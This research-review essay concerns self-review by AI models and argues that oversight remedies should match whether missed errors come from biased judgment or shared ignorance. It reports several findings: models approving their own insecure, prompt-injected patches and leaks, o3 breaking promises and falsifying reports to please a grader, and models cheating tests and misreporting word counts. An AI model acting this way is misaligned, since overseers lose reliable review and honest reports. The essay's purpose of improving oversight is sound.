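# Matching oversight remedies to the cause of failed self-review

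## Two ways self-review fails, and the argument for matching remedies

In self-review, a model checks work that it or another copy of it produced. For example, a language model might write a patch and then read it for bugs, or answer a question and then grade the answer. The reviewer sometimes approves work that contains an error, and this can happen for two reasons. Something in the situation may bias its verdict, such as having written the work itself or gaining when the work passes. Or it may lack the knowledge to recognize the error, in which case it would miss the error no matter who made it. Hiding the author's name could help with the first problem but looks useless for the second. This difference is the basis for an argument that overseers should find out what caused the failure and then choose a remedy that fits.

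### Where models check their own work

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, a vendor of AI code review. Of these respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Developers may not read the code closely, however, since 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail.

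At Anthropic, the model Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and machines now do most of the code review too. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the steps. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the changes in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the code. Once an engineer proposes the change for merging, more agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. A classifier then sorts the change by risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. The arrangement is therefore not obviously failing, though reverts only reflect errors that somebody noticed.

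Safety checks work in a similar way. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can access. When it wants to act outside the sandbox, a separate Codex agent can now decide in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this second agent approves about 99% of such requests. They separate the roles because training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat the approval step as an obstacle.

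Models also grade themselves during training. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions "self-rewarding" schemes, in which a model generates its own training rewards. Passing faulty work does more harm there than in code review, because training then rewards the error.

An error counts as missed when the work is wrong by some ground truth, such as a test run or an expert-verified answer, but the reviewer passes it. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models translate programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then judge whether the new version behaved like the old one. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2, which drops the remainder when dividing whole numbers, and 3.5 in Python 3, so a careless translation changes the results without any error message. Several models began their review by correctly explaining this difference, then concluded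 that the behaviour had not changed. Overall, the models caught about 68% of their own silent changes. One model approved all of its own, while the model that introduced the most caught every one, so a model's error rate is a poor guide to how many of its errors it will miss.

### One question that tells the causes apart

A reviewer can miss an error in its own work for two reasons. Its judgment may be distorted, meaning that it could recognise the error but authorship, reward or coordination with the author biased its verdict. Or there may be a shared knowledge gap, meaning that author and reviewer both lack what they need to recognise the error. The cause is distorted judgment if the same reviewer would have caught the same error in a stranger's work, and a shared knowledge gap if it would not.

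Suppose a programmer, Ruth, writes a loop that stops one item short. She reads the patch before merging, sees the loop she meant to write, and approves it. Last week she caught the same mistake in a colleague's patch within a minute.

Her colleague Imran works from a specification that lets customers claim a refund within 30 days. He assumes these are calendar days, but under the contract they are working days. His code and his tests both count calendar days, so every test passes. He would also approve a stranger's patch with the same mistake, and he would probably object to one that got the rule right. Reading the contract would help him, but anonymity or a bonus for finding bugs would not.

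In his textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, Glenford Myers gave both problems as reasons why programmers should not test their own programs. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland (2015) quote him as saying that most programmers cannot bring themselves to try to expose errors, and that a programmer who has misunderstood the specification will probably carry the misunderstanding into the tests. Purdue University's notes on the book, also titled *The Art of Software Testing*, give a further reason that fits Ruth better, which is that a programmer knows what her own code is supposed to do and so may not notice when it does something else. Under the question about the stranger, this counts as distorted judgment, though it sounds like a point about knowledge, because Ruth does notice such errors in someone else's code.

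The question has to be about the same error in the same code, because a stranger's work might contain easier errors. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) met this condition in *Self-Attribution Bias* by holding an action fixed and changing whether the conversation implied that the judging model had taken it. Models rated the action more leniently when the conversation implied it was their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a similar result from a test by Tsui, in which models corrected errors that came from outside but left identical ones in their own output.

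The stranger's work must also come without the other pressures to approve it. A reviewer who no longer sees her own name on the patch but still benefits when it passes may keep approving it, and her failure to flag the problem would then look like ignorance. A model can give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next, so the answer for a model is a rate rather than a yes or no.

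"Knowledge" here has to include facts, the skill to apply them, and access to the right document. The Python reviews show why facts alone are not enough. The models stated the rule that their own translation broke. They may have gone easy on themselves, or they may be unable to apply the rule to anybody's code. Only testing them on someone else's translation would show which. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a related criticism of audits of self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own output over another's. These audits count how often a judge wrongly picks its own output without checking whether it is simply a weak judge.

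### The argument in five premises

The remedies on offer fall into two groups. One group works on the reviewer's situation:

- Authorship blinding removes the cues from which a reviewer could tell that the work is its own.
- Incentive separation arranges rewards so that the reviewer gains nothing when the work passes.
- Anti-collusion measures stop author and reviewer from coordinating on a favourable verdict.

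The other group of remedies adds something the reviewer did not have, such as a different reviewer, a tool that runs the code, or a fact from outside.

1. Every error that a reviewer misses in its own work goes back to one of two causes, distorted judgment or a shared knowledge gap.
2. Authorship blinding, incentive separation and anti-collusion measures recover only errors that the reviewer was able to see.
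3. Only added information exposes the rest.
4. It is possible to measure the two shares apart.
5. An overseer should therefore measure first, and buy the remedy for the larger share.

Suppose a model has passed 100 of its own faulty patches. A developer then presents the same patches to the model as a stranger's work, with no consequences attached to the verdict, and it passes 70 of them again. On the second premise, even perfect blinding and incentives can catch at most 30 of the errors. If the developer has money for only one remedy, it should go on a different reviewer or a better test suite. If the model had passed only 10 of the 100 the second time, the same reasoning would favour blinding or a change of incentives, which may require little more than opening a new session or rewriting an instruction.

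The third premise is that only information will close a knowledge gap, which leaves open whether information also helps against distorted judgment. Myers thought it did. In the extract that forms O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*, he advises testers to write down the exact expected output before running a test, because they have a subconscious desire to see the correct result and will read a plausible wrong one as right. Ruth already knows enough to spot a missing item, but a written "10 items" next to an output of 9 would still make the bug hard to overlook.

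People who set up AI review already partly reason this way. A UT Austin lecture, *Models should verify each other*, begins with a coding agent that fixes a leak of cached data between customers, runs its tests and reports that the fix is correct. The lecture lists the weaknesses of this self-review and gives a remedy for each. The agent's own diagnosis anchors its second look, so the reviewer should start fresh from the code. A helpful tone drifts toward approval, so the review instructions should ask for findings, not praise. Both of these remedies address distorted judgment. Another addresses shared ignorance. Models from one developer may have the same blind spot, so a different developer's model should do the review. Students learn to apply all the remedies every time. The five premises add a measuring step, which could show that half of the remedies are a waste of money.

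### Three kinds of independence in software engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. For critical software, customers often pay a separate team for independent verification and validation, which checks that a program matches its specification and does the job people need it for. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) published the current edition of the standard reference, IEEE 1012, in August 2025. An annex, already listed in the contents of the edition from IEEE (2012), defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. NASA uses the same three parts in its software assurance standard, whose text appears in NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*.

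Technical independence means that the people who verify the software took no part in developing it. NASA's reason is that their different perspective lets them detect subtle errors that the developers overlook. A committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s also wanted the verifying team to form its own understanding of the problem, without influence from the developers, and to use its own tools (National Academies, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*). Where the two teams have to share a tool, such as a compiler, the verifiers should run extra tests on it so that it does not mask errors. These tests are plainly a precaution against a shared knowledge gap, since a faulty compiler can mislead both teams whatever their motives.

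Managerial independence puts the verifiers in a different organisation from the developers. The verifiers choose which parts to analyse and which methods to use, and the developers cannot approve or withhold their findings. Financial independence places control of the verification budget outside the development organisation. Both address distorted judgment by removing a manager or funder who wants the software to pass, but neither helps a team that has misread the specification. Financial independence is also meant to ensure that the money does not run out before the checking is done.

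Technical independence addresses both causes. NASA argues that developers cannot be completely objective about their own work, and that adding people to the team will not fix this, since in-house checkers still feel that the product is theirs. Outsiders lack that attachment, and they also know different things. The Shuttle committee saw both failures together in firms that verify their own software through a separate department. Peer pressure can delay bad news, and errors of omission slip through because the departments share an organisation and corporate culture.

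Independence can also cause delays. The Air Force told the committee that the further its verifiers were from the development team, the longer their findings took to arrive. This is some support for using only the kind of independence one needs, although the committee was relaying experience and had not run an experiment comparing different kinds.

### How accountants match safeguards to threats

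Accountants have gone further than engineers in sorting the problem by cause. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics for the profession worldwide. Its *Now Available* (2025) announced the current edition on 7 October 2025. One part of the code, new provisions on using an outside expert's work, does not take effect until 15 December 2026, according to IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025).

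IESBA's *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) names five threats to an accountant's conduct: self-review, self-interest, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A self-review threat arises when an accountant relies on an earlier judgment by herself or someone in her firm, and may not evaluate it properly. IESBA gives examples of safeguards and notes which threats each might address. The table adds a sixth row for missing competence, which has its own safeguards but isn't one of the five named threats.

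| Threat | Example | What might address it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | An accountant reports on a financial system that she set up | A reviewer from outside the team |
| Self-interest | An accountant earns a commission on a product she recommends | Telling the client about the commission |
| Familiarity | A member of the audit team has worked with the client for many years | Separate teams for the audit and for other services |
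| Advocacy | An accountant promotes a client's shares | Separate teams for the audit and for other services |
| Intimidation | A reviewer reports to the partner whose work she reviews | A different reporting line |
| Missing competence | The team lacks the skills for the job | Competent staff, a realistic timetable, experts |

IESBA's five named threats mostly concern influences that bias judgment. Self-review corresponds to authorship, and self-interest to reward. Familiarity is the closest to collusion, although when two partners each review the other's engagement, a clear invitation to collude, IESBA classes the threat as self-interest. It also classes missing competence as a self-interest threat, which makes sense because a firm may want the fee for a job it cannot do. The safeguards for missing competence are still the ones the matching argument would predict, namely people who know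 more and time to learn.

An accountant's order of work also resembles the fifth premise. She must identify a threat and evaluate how serious it is before she removes the circumstance behind it, applies a safeguard, or turns the work down. But she evaluates the threat by judging what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude, and nobody counts missed errors. The remedies also don't match the threats one-to-one. Having another firm redo part of the work might address all five threats, and IESBA recommends expert advice against both bias and ignorance.

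Review by another firm can catch so much because the new reviewer differs from the author in several ways at once. She did not write the work, she has other interests, and she has learned different things. Accountants and engineers therefore seldom need to know which of these differences caught the error. With models, the differences can be separated. Under international quality standards, a partner who led an audit must wait two years before acting as its quality reviewer. A developer can give a model a comparable break by opening a new session, in which the reviewer has no memory of writing the patch. But it has the same training, and if that training left it with Imran's reading of "30 days", it will read the patch as he would. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes independence of context from independence of model, and notes that earlier review systems have mostly varied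 the context while keeping a single underlying model.

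## Hiding authorship from the reviewer

Blinding a reviewer takes more than withholding the author's name, because a model can detect its own authorship from at least three cues. A label may state who wrote the work. The work may sit in a part of the conversation where only the model's own words appear. The text may also have the model's habits of phrasing, or support an answer the model would also give. Ruth has all three cues when she reviews her own patch, because her name is at the top, she wrote it in the same window ten minutes ago, and she recognizes her variable names.

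The second premise of the matching argument is that blinding recovers only errors the reviewer was able to see. This is close to true by definition, since a well-blinded review presents the work as a stranger's. Experiments can still measure how many of those errors blinding recovers in practice, and test whether hiding one cue is enough while the others remain.

### Position in the conversation

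A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's messages and the model's replies, so whatever stands in the place of a reply looks like the model's own work. Khullar and colleagues relied on this to vary the apparent author, and asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for ratings in three formats:

- In the same-turn format, the model writes a patch and rates it within a single reply.
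- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the fresh-context format, a new conversation begins with a user's message that contains the patch and asks for a rating.

The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that come with tests. The tests determined which patches were correct, and the models rated correctness on a ten-point scale.

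The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from faulty ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A reviewer that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It fell because the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of correct patches.

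This is a clear case of distorted judgment. GPT-5 could already tell its good patches from its bad ones almost perfectly, but it needed the patch moved to a new conversation to do so. Because its score there was nearly perfect, the result is a poor guide to harder tasks, where the reviewer would miss many errors in any format.

The format alone does not explain the drop. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches formatted to look like its own. Across the other models too, ratings rose most when the judge had actually written the work. Position therefore seems to act together with something in the text. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of patches written by others can measure an AUROC of 0.99, then use it on patches the reviewer wrote itself, where it does worse.

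Security reviews were also affected. Khullar and colleagues tested them using prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. They planted code comments, styled as notes from a maintainer, that asked for unsafe practices such as running shell commands insecurely. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instruction, and asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that the model had written it.

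In a simulation where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the same leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. The opposite change also happened, but five to ten times less often.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Copying the work into a new context and asking for the rating there was effective. Anthropic's Claude Code team already does this with its second reviewing agent. Developers may be tempted to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation instead, because it is simpler and also cheaper, since the system can reuse stored computation. However, the tasks in these experiments were short, and nobody knows how large the bias is after an agent has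 worked for hours.

The bias may also depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether a model that had written a draft accepted corrections to it less often than a fresh model did, when a program had already verified that the corrections were right. In four models, the preference for the existing draft was weak or absent. Accepting a proposed fix may be easier than finding the fault unaided.

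### What a fresh session changes

The obvious way to apply this fix in everyday use is to open a new session and paste in the work. Song tested this in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), planted five errors in each, and looked for errors under four arrangements. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error. The last column below gives the probability of an F1 difference at least as large as the one observed if that arrangement were as good as a fresh session given only the work.

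| What the reviewer had | F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh session with the work alone | 28.6% | |
| The original session, for one review | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| A fresh session with the work and the original request | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| The original session, for a second review | 21.7% | 0.004 |

A fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance. This supports blinding much less strongly than the GPT-5 result does. One reason may be that the errors were in lines deliberately added to the original work, whereas Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged what they had actually written.

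The records are also poor. The session that ran the experiment transcribed the reviews into result files, and nobody kept the models' raw output. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so they may not be genuine model output. The revised results exclude that run, but the remaining runs are also unverified. The exclusion matters because the fresh session would have beaten all three alternatives at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 if that run had been included.

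Language is a further complication. The work was in Korean, and reviewers in the original session wrote in Korean, while those in fresh sessions wrote in English. Writing in English may have helped them reason, but it may also have lowered their scores, because the scoring program compared their findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Whatever the exact figures, both kinds of single review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The crude scoring may account for some of these misses. The rest are errors the model still missed in a new session, and under the matching argument the remedy for them is a different reviewer or more information.

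Besides hiding the author, a new session removes a long history that may distract the model. Song estimates that a production session often holds more than 50,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), compared with about 5,000 for a fresh review. An improvement could therefore come from the shorter text as much as from blinding.

The discarded history might also have contained something useful. Errors about whether the work would function in its intended setting were the hardest to find, and the same-session reviewer found 18% of them, against 13% in a fresh session. Song did not test this difference. Giving the fresh reviewer the original request did not help, since it then found only 9%. Still, Imran's mistake about refund dates shows the danger of discarding the history. If the customer had mentioned working days early in the conversation, a reviewer in a new session could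 not have known.

### A stated label

The most familiar form of blinding is removing the author's name. Khullar and colleagues tested how much stated authorship matters by showing models an insecure patch in a fresh context. They told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings in the three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Moving the patch into the model's own replies changed the ratings much more.

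Labels had a more consistent effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models chose 20 ingredients for a story, such as an event or a character, from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored such selections for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because all the selections drew on the same list, writing style could not reveal which model had made them.

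The researchers took pairs of selections that a judge had scored about equally without labels, then presented them again with labels. Labelling a selection "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was the same whether the label was true or false, and all ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with no label, six judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's.

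These two findings are closer than they sound. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, while half a point is 5% of the distance from 0 to 10. The tasks also differed greatly. The originality of a set of story ingredients is a matter of judgment, whereas a patch either has a security hole or does not, so the label had less room to influence the code reviews. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the feasibility score. They did not test tasks with verifiable answers.

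Labelling work with a model's name reveals that the work is the reviewer's own only if the reviewer knows what it is called. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, showed models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked them to put one after each word in a list of good and bad words. On its public website, GPT-4o answered in GPT's favour on 98% of items when the alternative was Gemini. Through the developer interface, the figure was 53%, close to the 50% that would show no preference. GPT-4o apparently did not know its own identity there, and when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

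The researchers then used a one-line instruction to tell GPT-4o which model it was. It favoured GPT on 94% of items when told it was ChatGPT, but on 0.2% when told it was Gemini.

Assigned identity also had a small effect on more practical judgments. The researchers asked GPT-4o and a Gemini model to rate job candidates who had praised a particular model, as well as security software and medical chatbots built on one. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. For example, when GPT-4o was assigned the ChatGPT identity, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. The largest gap was about 0.55 points.

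Lehr and colleagues changed what the reviewer believed about itself, while Khullar and colleagues changed what it believed about the author, so both results can be right. Lehr and colleagues never had a model check its own output, so their results are weak evidence about missed errors. They do suggest that blinding should cover the reviewer's instructions as well as the work, because the label "GPT wrote this" identifies a patch as the reviewer's own only if the reviewer has been told that it is GPT.

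An author's reputation can also bias a reviewer. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged texts under true and false names. The name Claude raised scores whichever model wrote the text, and the name Gemini lowered them. False names changed a text's preference rate by up to 50 percentage points. Gemini gave its own texts low scores when they were correctly labelled, the opposite of self-preference. Claude's apparent preference for itself may likewise come partly from the good reputation of its name.

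Hiding names seems unlikely to help much with more recent models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered doctors' questions and each ranked all eight answers. When names were hidden, a model placed its own answer an average of 1.24 positions higher than the other models did. When names were shown, the difference was 1.15, so hiding them did not reduce the bias. Some models may not have known which name was theirs, however, because their instructions described them as expert American physicians.

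Removing the authorship label takes almost no effort and guards against reputation effects, so there is little reason to leave it on. But the medical judges still favoured their own answers when they saw only the text.

### Style and content

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the text. They gave models passages of about 4,200 words with multiple-choice questions, and each model chose an answer and explained it briefly. A judge then saw two unlabelled answers, one of them its own, and decided which was correct. They kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, showed each pair in both orders, and discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

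A judge's preference for its own answer is harmful only when that answer is wrong and the rival's is right. Accuracy in these harmful cases is the share in which the judge picks the rival's answer. Larger models were better judges overall but did noticeably worse in harmful cases. In these cases, judges also tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own when asked separately (correlation 0.63). This suggested that a judge might stop favouring its answer if it could no longer recognise it.

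They began with a very small edit. Another model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms, leaving the chosen option and the meaning alone. All five of the main judges became more accurate in harmful cases. Mahbub and Feng then repeated the test with four further judges:

| Judge | Accuracy in harmful cases, before | After | Change in overall accuracy | Recognised own answer, before | After |
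|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3 | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3 | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1 | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains are real but modest, between 3 and 7 percentage points. Even after the edit, three of the four judges chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Oddly, Mistral's model almost never identified its own answer, yet before the edit it preferred that answer in nearly three quarters of harmful cases. Its preference probably didn't come from an ability to identify the answer as its own.

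A clumsy synonym could also have made the judge's answer worse, giving the judge a legitimate reason to like it less. To check this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and these judges changed their preferences much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after editing, and found no difference in quality.

Editing can make a judge abandon its own answer when it was right to prefer it. Across harmful and harmless cases combined, six of the nine judges became more accurate and three became less so, with changes ranging from a gain of 5.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B to a loss of 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 abandoned enough correct answers after the edit to lower its overall accuracy, even though its strong harmful preference for its own answers had made it look like a good candidate for blinding.

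When Mahbub and Feng had judges paraphrase their rival's answer, the judges became better at picking out their own answer and chose it more often when it was wrong. The researchers had expected paraphrasing to help more than changing two words had, because both answers would then be in the judge's own style.

Their explanation is that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge relied on what the answers claimed. It had chosen option B, so it preferred the text that argued for B and identified that text as its own. If this is right, much of the preference that remains after disguising the text comes from a knowledge gap that the judge shares with the author. A judge that would choose the wrong answer itself will prefer that answer whoever wrote it, so hiding the author will not fix the problem. People may disagree about whether this preference counts as bias.

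But the judge held the same belief before the paraphrase, so belief alone does not obviously explain why the preference grew. Perhaps a model restates an argument badly when it thinks the argument is wrong. The human raters compared answers before and after synonym replacement, so their verdict does not show whether the paraphrases were as good as the originals.

Mahbub and Feng set style against belief by pairing the rival's correct option with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with an explanation written by the rival. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option, while the two weaker judges became less accurate. This suggests that style influenced the stronger judges, but the experiment did not rule out that their own explanations were more persuasive.

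By contrast, when Chae and colleagues removed style altogether, the judges showed no general preference for their own unlabelled selections of story ingredients. This was after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The models still made distinctive choices, as a simple statistical classifier could tell which of the ten had made a selection about 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Similar choices were therefore not enough to produce a preference in this study, but agreement may matter more when a question has one right answer and the judge has already chosen a wrong one.

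Harmful self-preference may also have been less common than it appeared. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the reading test but replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. This roughly tests whether the judge would have caught the error in another model's work. Llama-4-Scout had chosen its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it chose the other model's. For two smaller models, the extra preference disappeared. This suggests that most of these mistakes did not depend on authorship, so even hiding it perfectly would not have prevented them.

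Code may be easier to disguise than prose, because one can change how a program looks and then run it to confirm it still does the same thing. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model rewrite programs by two Llama models in a different style. When Llama-3.3-70B's program was wrong and GPT-4o's was right, Llama chose correctly 39% of the time before the rewrite and 50% after it. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%. Across the two Llama judges and six rival models, accuracy rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and stayed the same in the other four. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested models on code before and after removing differences in style, and it also attributes their ability to tell who wrote the code to surface cues.

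A developer using this method in practice would face two difficulties. First, most of the evidence concerns a choice between two answers, whereas a code reviewer usually has one patch and must decide whether it is good enough. Second, about 2% of the rewritten programs gave different output from the originals. The researchers could discard those programs, but a developer who reviews a rewritten patch and then merges the original has to be sure that the two behave alike, including in cases the tests do not cover.

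### Blinding in human peer review

Scientific journals have long experience with hiding authors' names from reviewers, and a field experiment in finance measured how this affects reviewers' verdicts. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a paper by two economists at the same university, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. Both also helped run the experiment. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and each received a version that named Smith, Inoua or no author.

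A famous name might affect who agrees to review a paper as well as how they judge it. The main comparison therefore uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author. These reviewers saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript.

| Author shown on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| Nobody | 48.2% | 23.6% |
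| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The paper was identical in all three cases, and nobody could find its authors online because they had not yet posted or presented it. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings on all six of the journal's specific questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. The name affected how they read the evidence as well as how they felt about the paper overall.

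This is stronger evidence about labels than most of the AI studies provide, because the reviewers were making real recommendations to a journal. However, it concerns reputation, since no reviewer was judging their own work. The closest parallel is the effect of putting the name Claude or Gemini on a text. The results also show that blinding does not always make reviewers stricter, since hiding Smith's name more than doubled the rejection rate but hiding Inoua's lowered it.

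Hiding Smith's name gave reviewers no new knowledge. If it led more of them to object, they must already have been capable of making those objections, as the second premise predicts. But nobody established whether the paper deserved rejection, so the trial shows that a name can change a verdict without showing which verdict was correct.

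## Separating the reviewer's incentives and preventing collusion

Hiding the author's name doesn't change the reviewer's rewards. If Ruth earns a bonus for every patch that ships, she has a reason to approve all of them, whoever wrote them. A colleague who owes her a favour has a similar reason to approve hers. Under the second premise of the matching argument, these pressures work like authorship, so removing them should recover only the errors that the reviewer was able to see. This prediction needs qualifying, because rewards also affect how hard a reviewer looks.

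### What an incentive is for a model

Unlike a person, a model can have an incentive without wanting anything. Its incentive is a pattern of behavior that training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. If approving work tended to score well, the model will tend to approve work. The main Codex agent's push to finish tasks was an incentive of this kind.

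Some models go further and act on what they believe the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from behaviour that earns reward without the model representing reward. If a reviewer approves work only out of habit, telling it that nobody gains from the approval will probably do little, and the developer will have to retrain the reviewer. If the reviewer is trying to satisfy a grader, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its verdicts.

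To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty; the other set reverses these preferences. None of the documents described how models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

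Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

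The late version could clearly keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

In earlier trials, the researchers taught models about only one party's preference, and the models inferred that the other parties agreed. A model that wanted to please users might then have copied the grader's taste for the users' sake. Giving the parties opposite preferences rules this out.

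Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference during training, whether it conflicted with the preference of users, that of OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less when two of those other parties disagreed, so later versions of the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

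All of this comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and no model reviewed any work. It is evidence that rewards can distort what a capable model does, but it can't be used to estimate how many errors a reviewer misses for that reason. The effect also varies in strength between models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat the tests. In one test of coding style, that training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

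The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might not believe the statement, or might recognise a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. A developer who writes "you gain nothing if this patch passes" into a reviewer's instructions faces the same two problems. Rewriting an instruction is easy, but it may change the reviewer's incentives much less than changing what training rewards.

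### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI changed the training reward itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that gives a model two outputs with separate rewards:

1. The model answers the user as usual. Its reward for the answer depends on many things at once, including correctness, style, helpfulness and safety.
2. A system message then asks for a confession, a report on the answer it has just given.
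3. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. It checks whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. That score applies only to the confession. It never raises or lowers the reward for the answer.

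Self-review can be rewarded separately from the task. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they think being honest with the second grader is usually easier than deceiving it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. If it is trained to maximise reward, it will cheat. Now suppose that a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the second grader. The model can instead describe exactly how it cheated, which the grader can check far more easily than it could have found the problem alone. Honesty earns more reward as long as the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time, so the grader does not have to be hard to fool.

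OpenAI tested this by training a model against a weak judge. The task was to write text with a prescribed number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label its sentences with false word counts, and the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers as training went on. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. The same model and judge produced opposite trends under different rewards, which is the best evidence that the separation matters, although a false word count is an unusually easy fault to admit and check.

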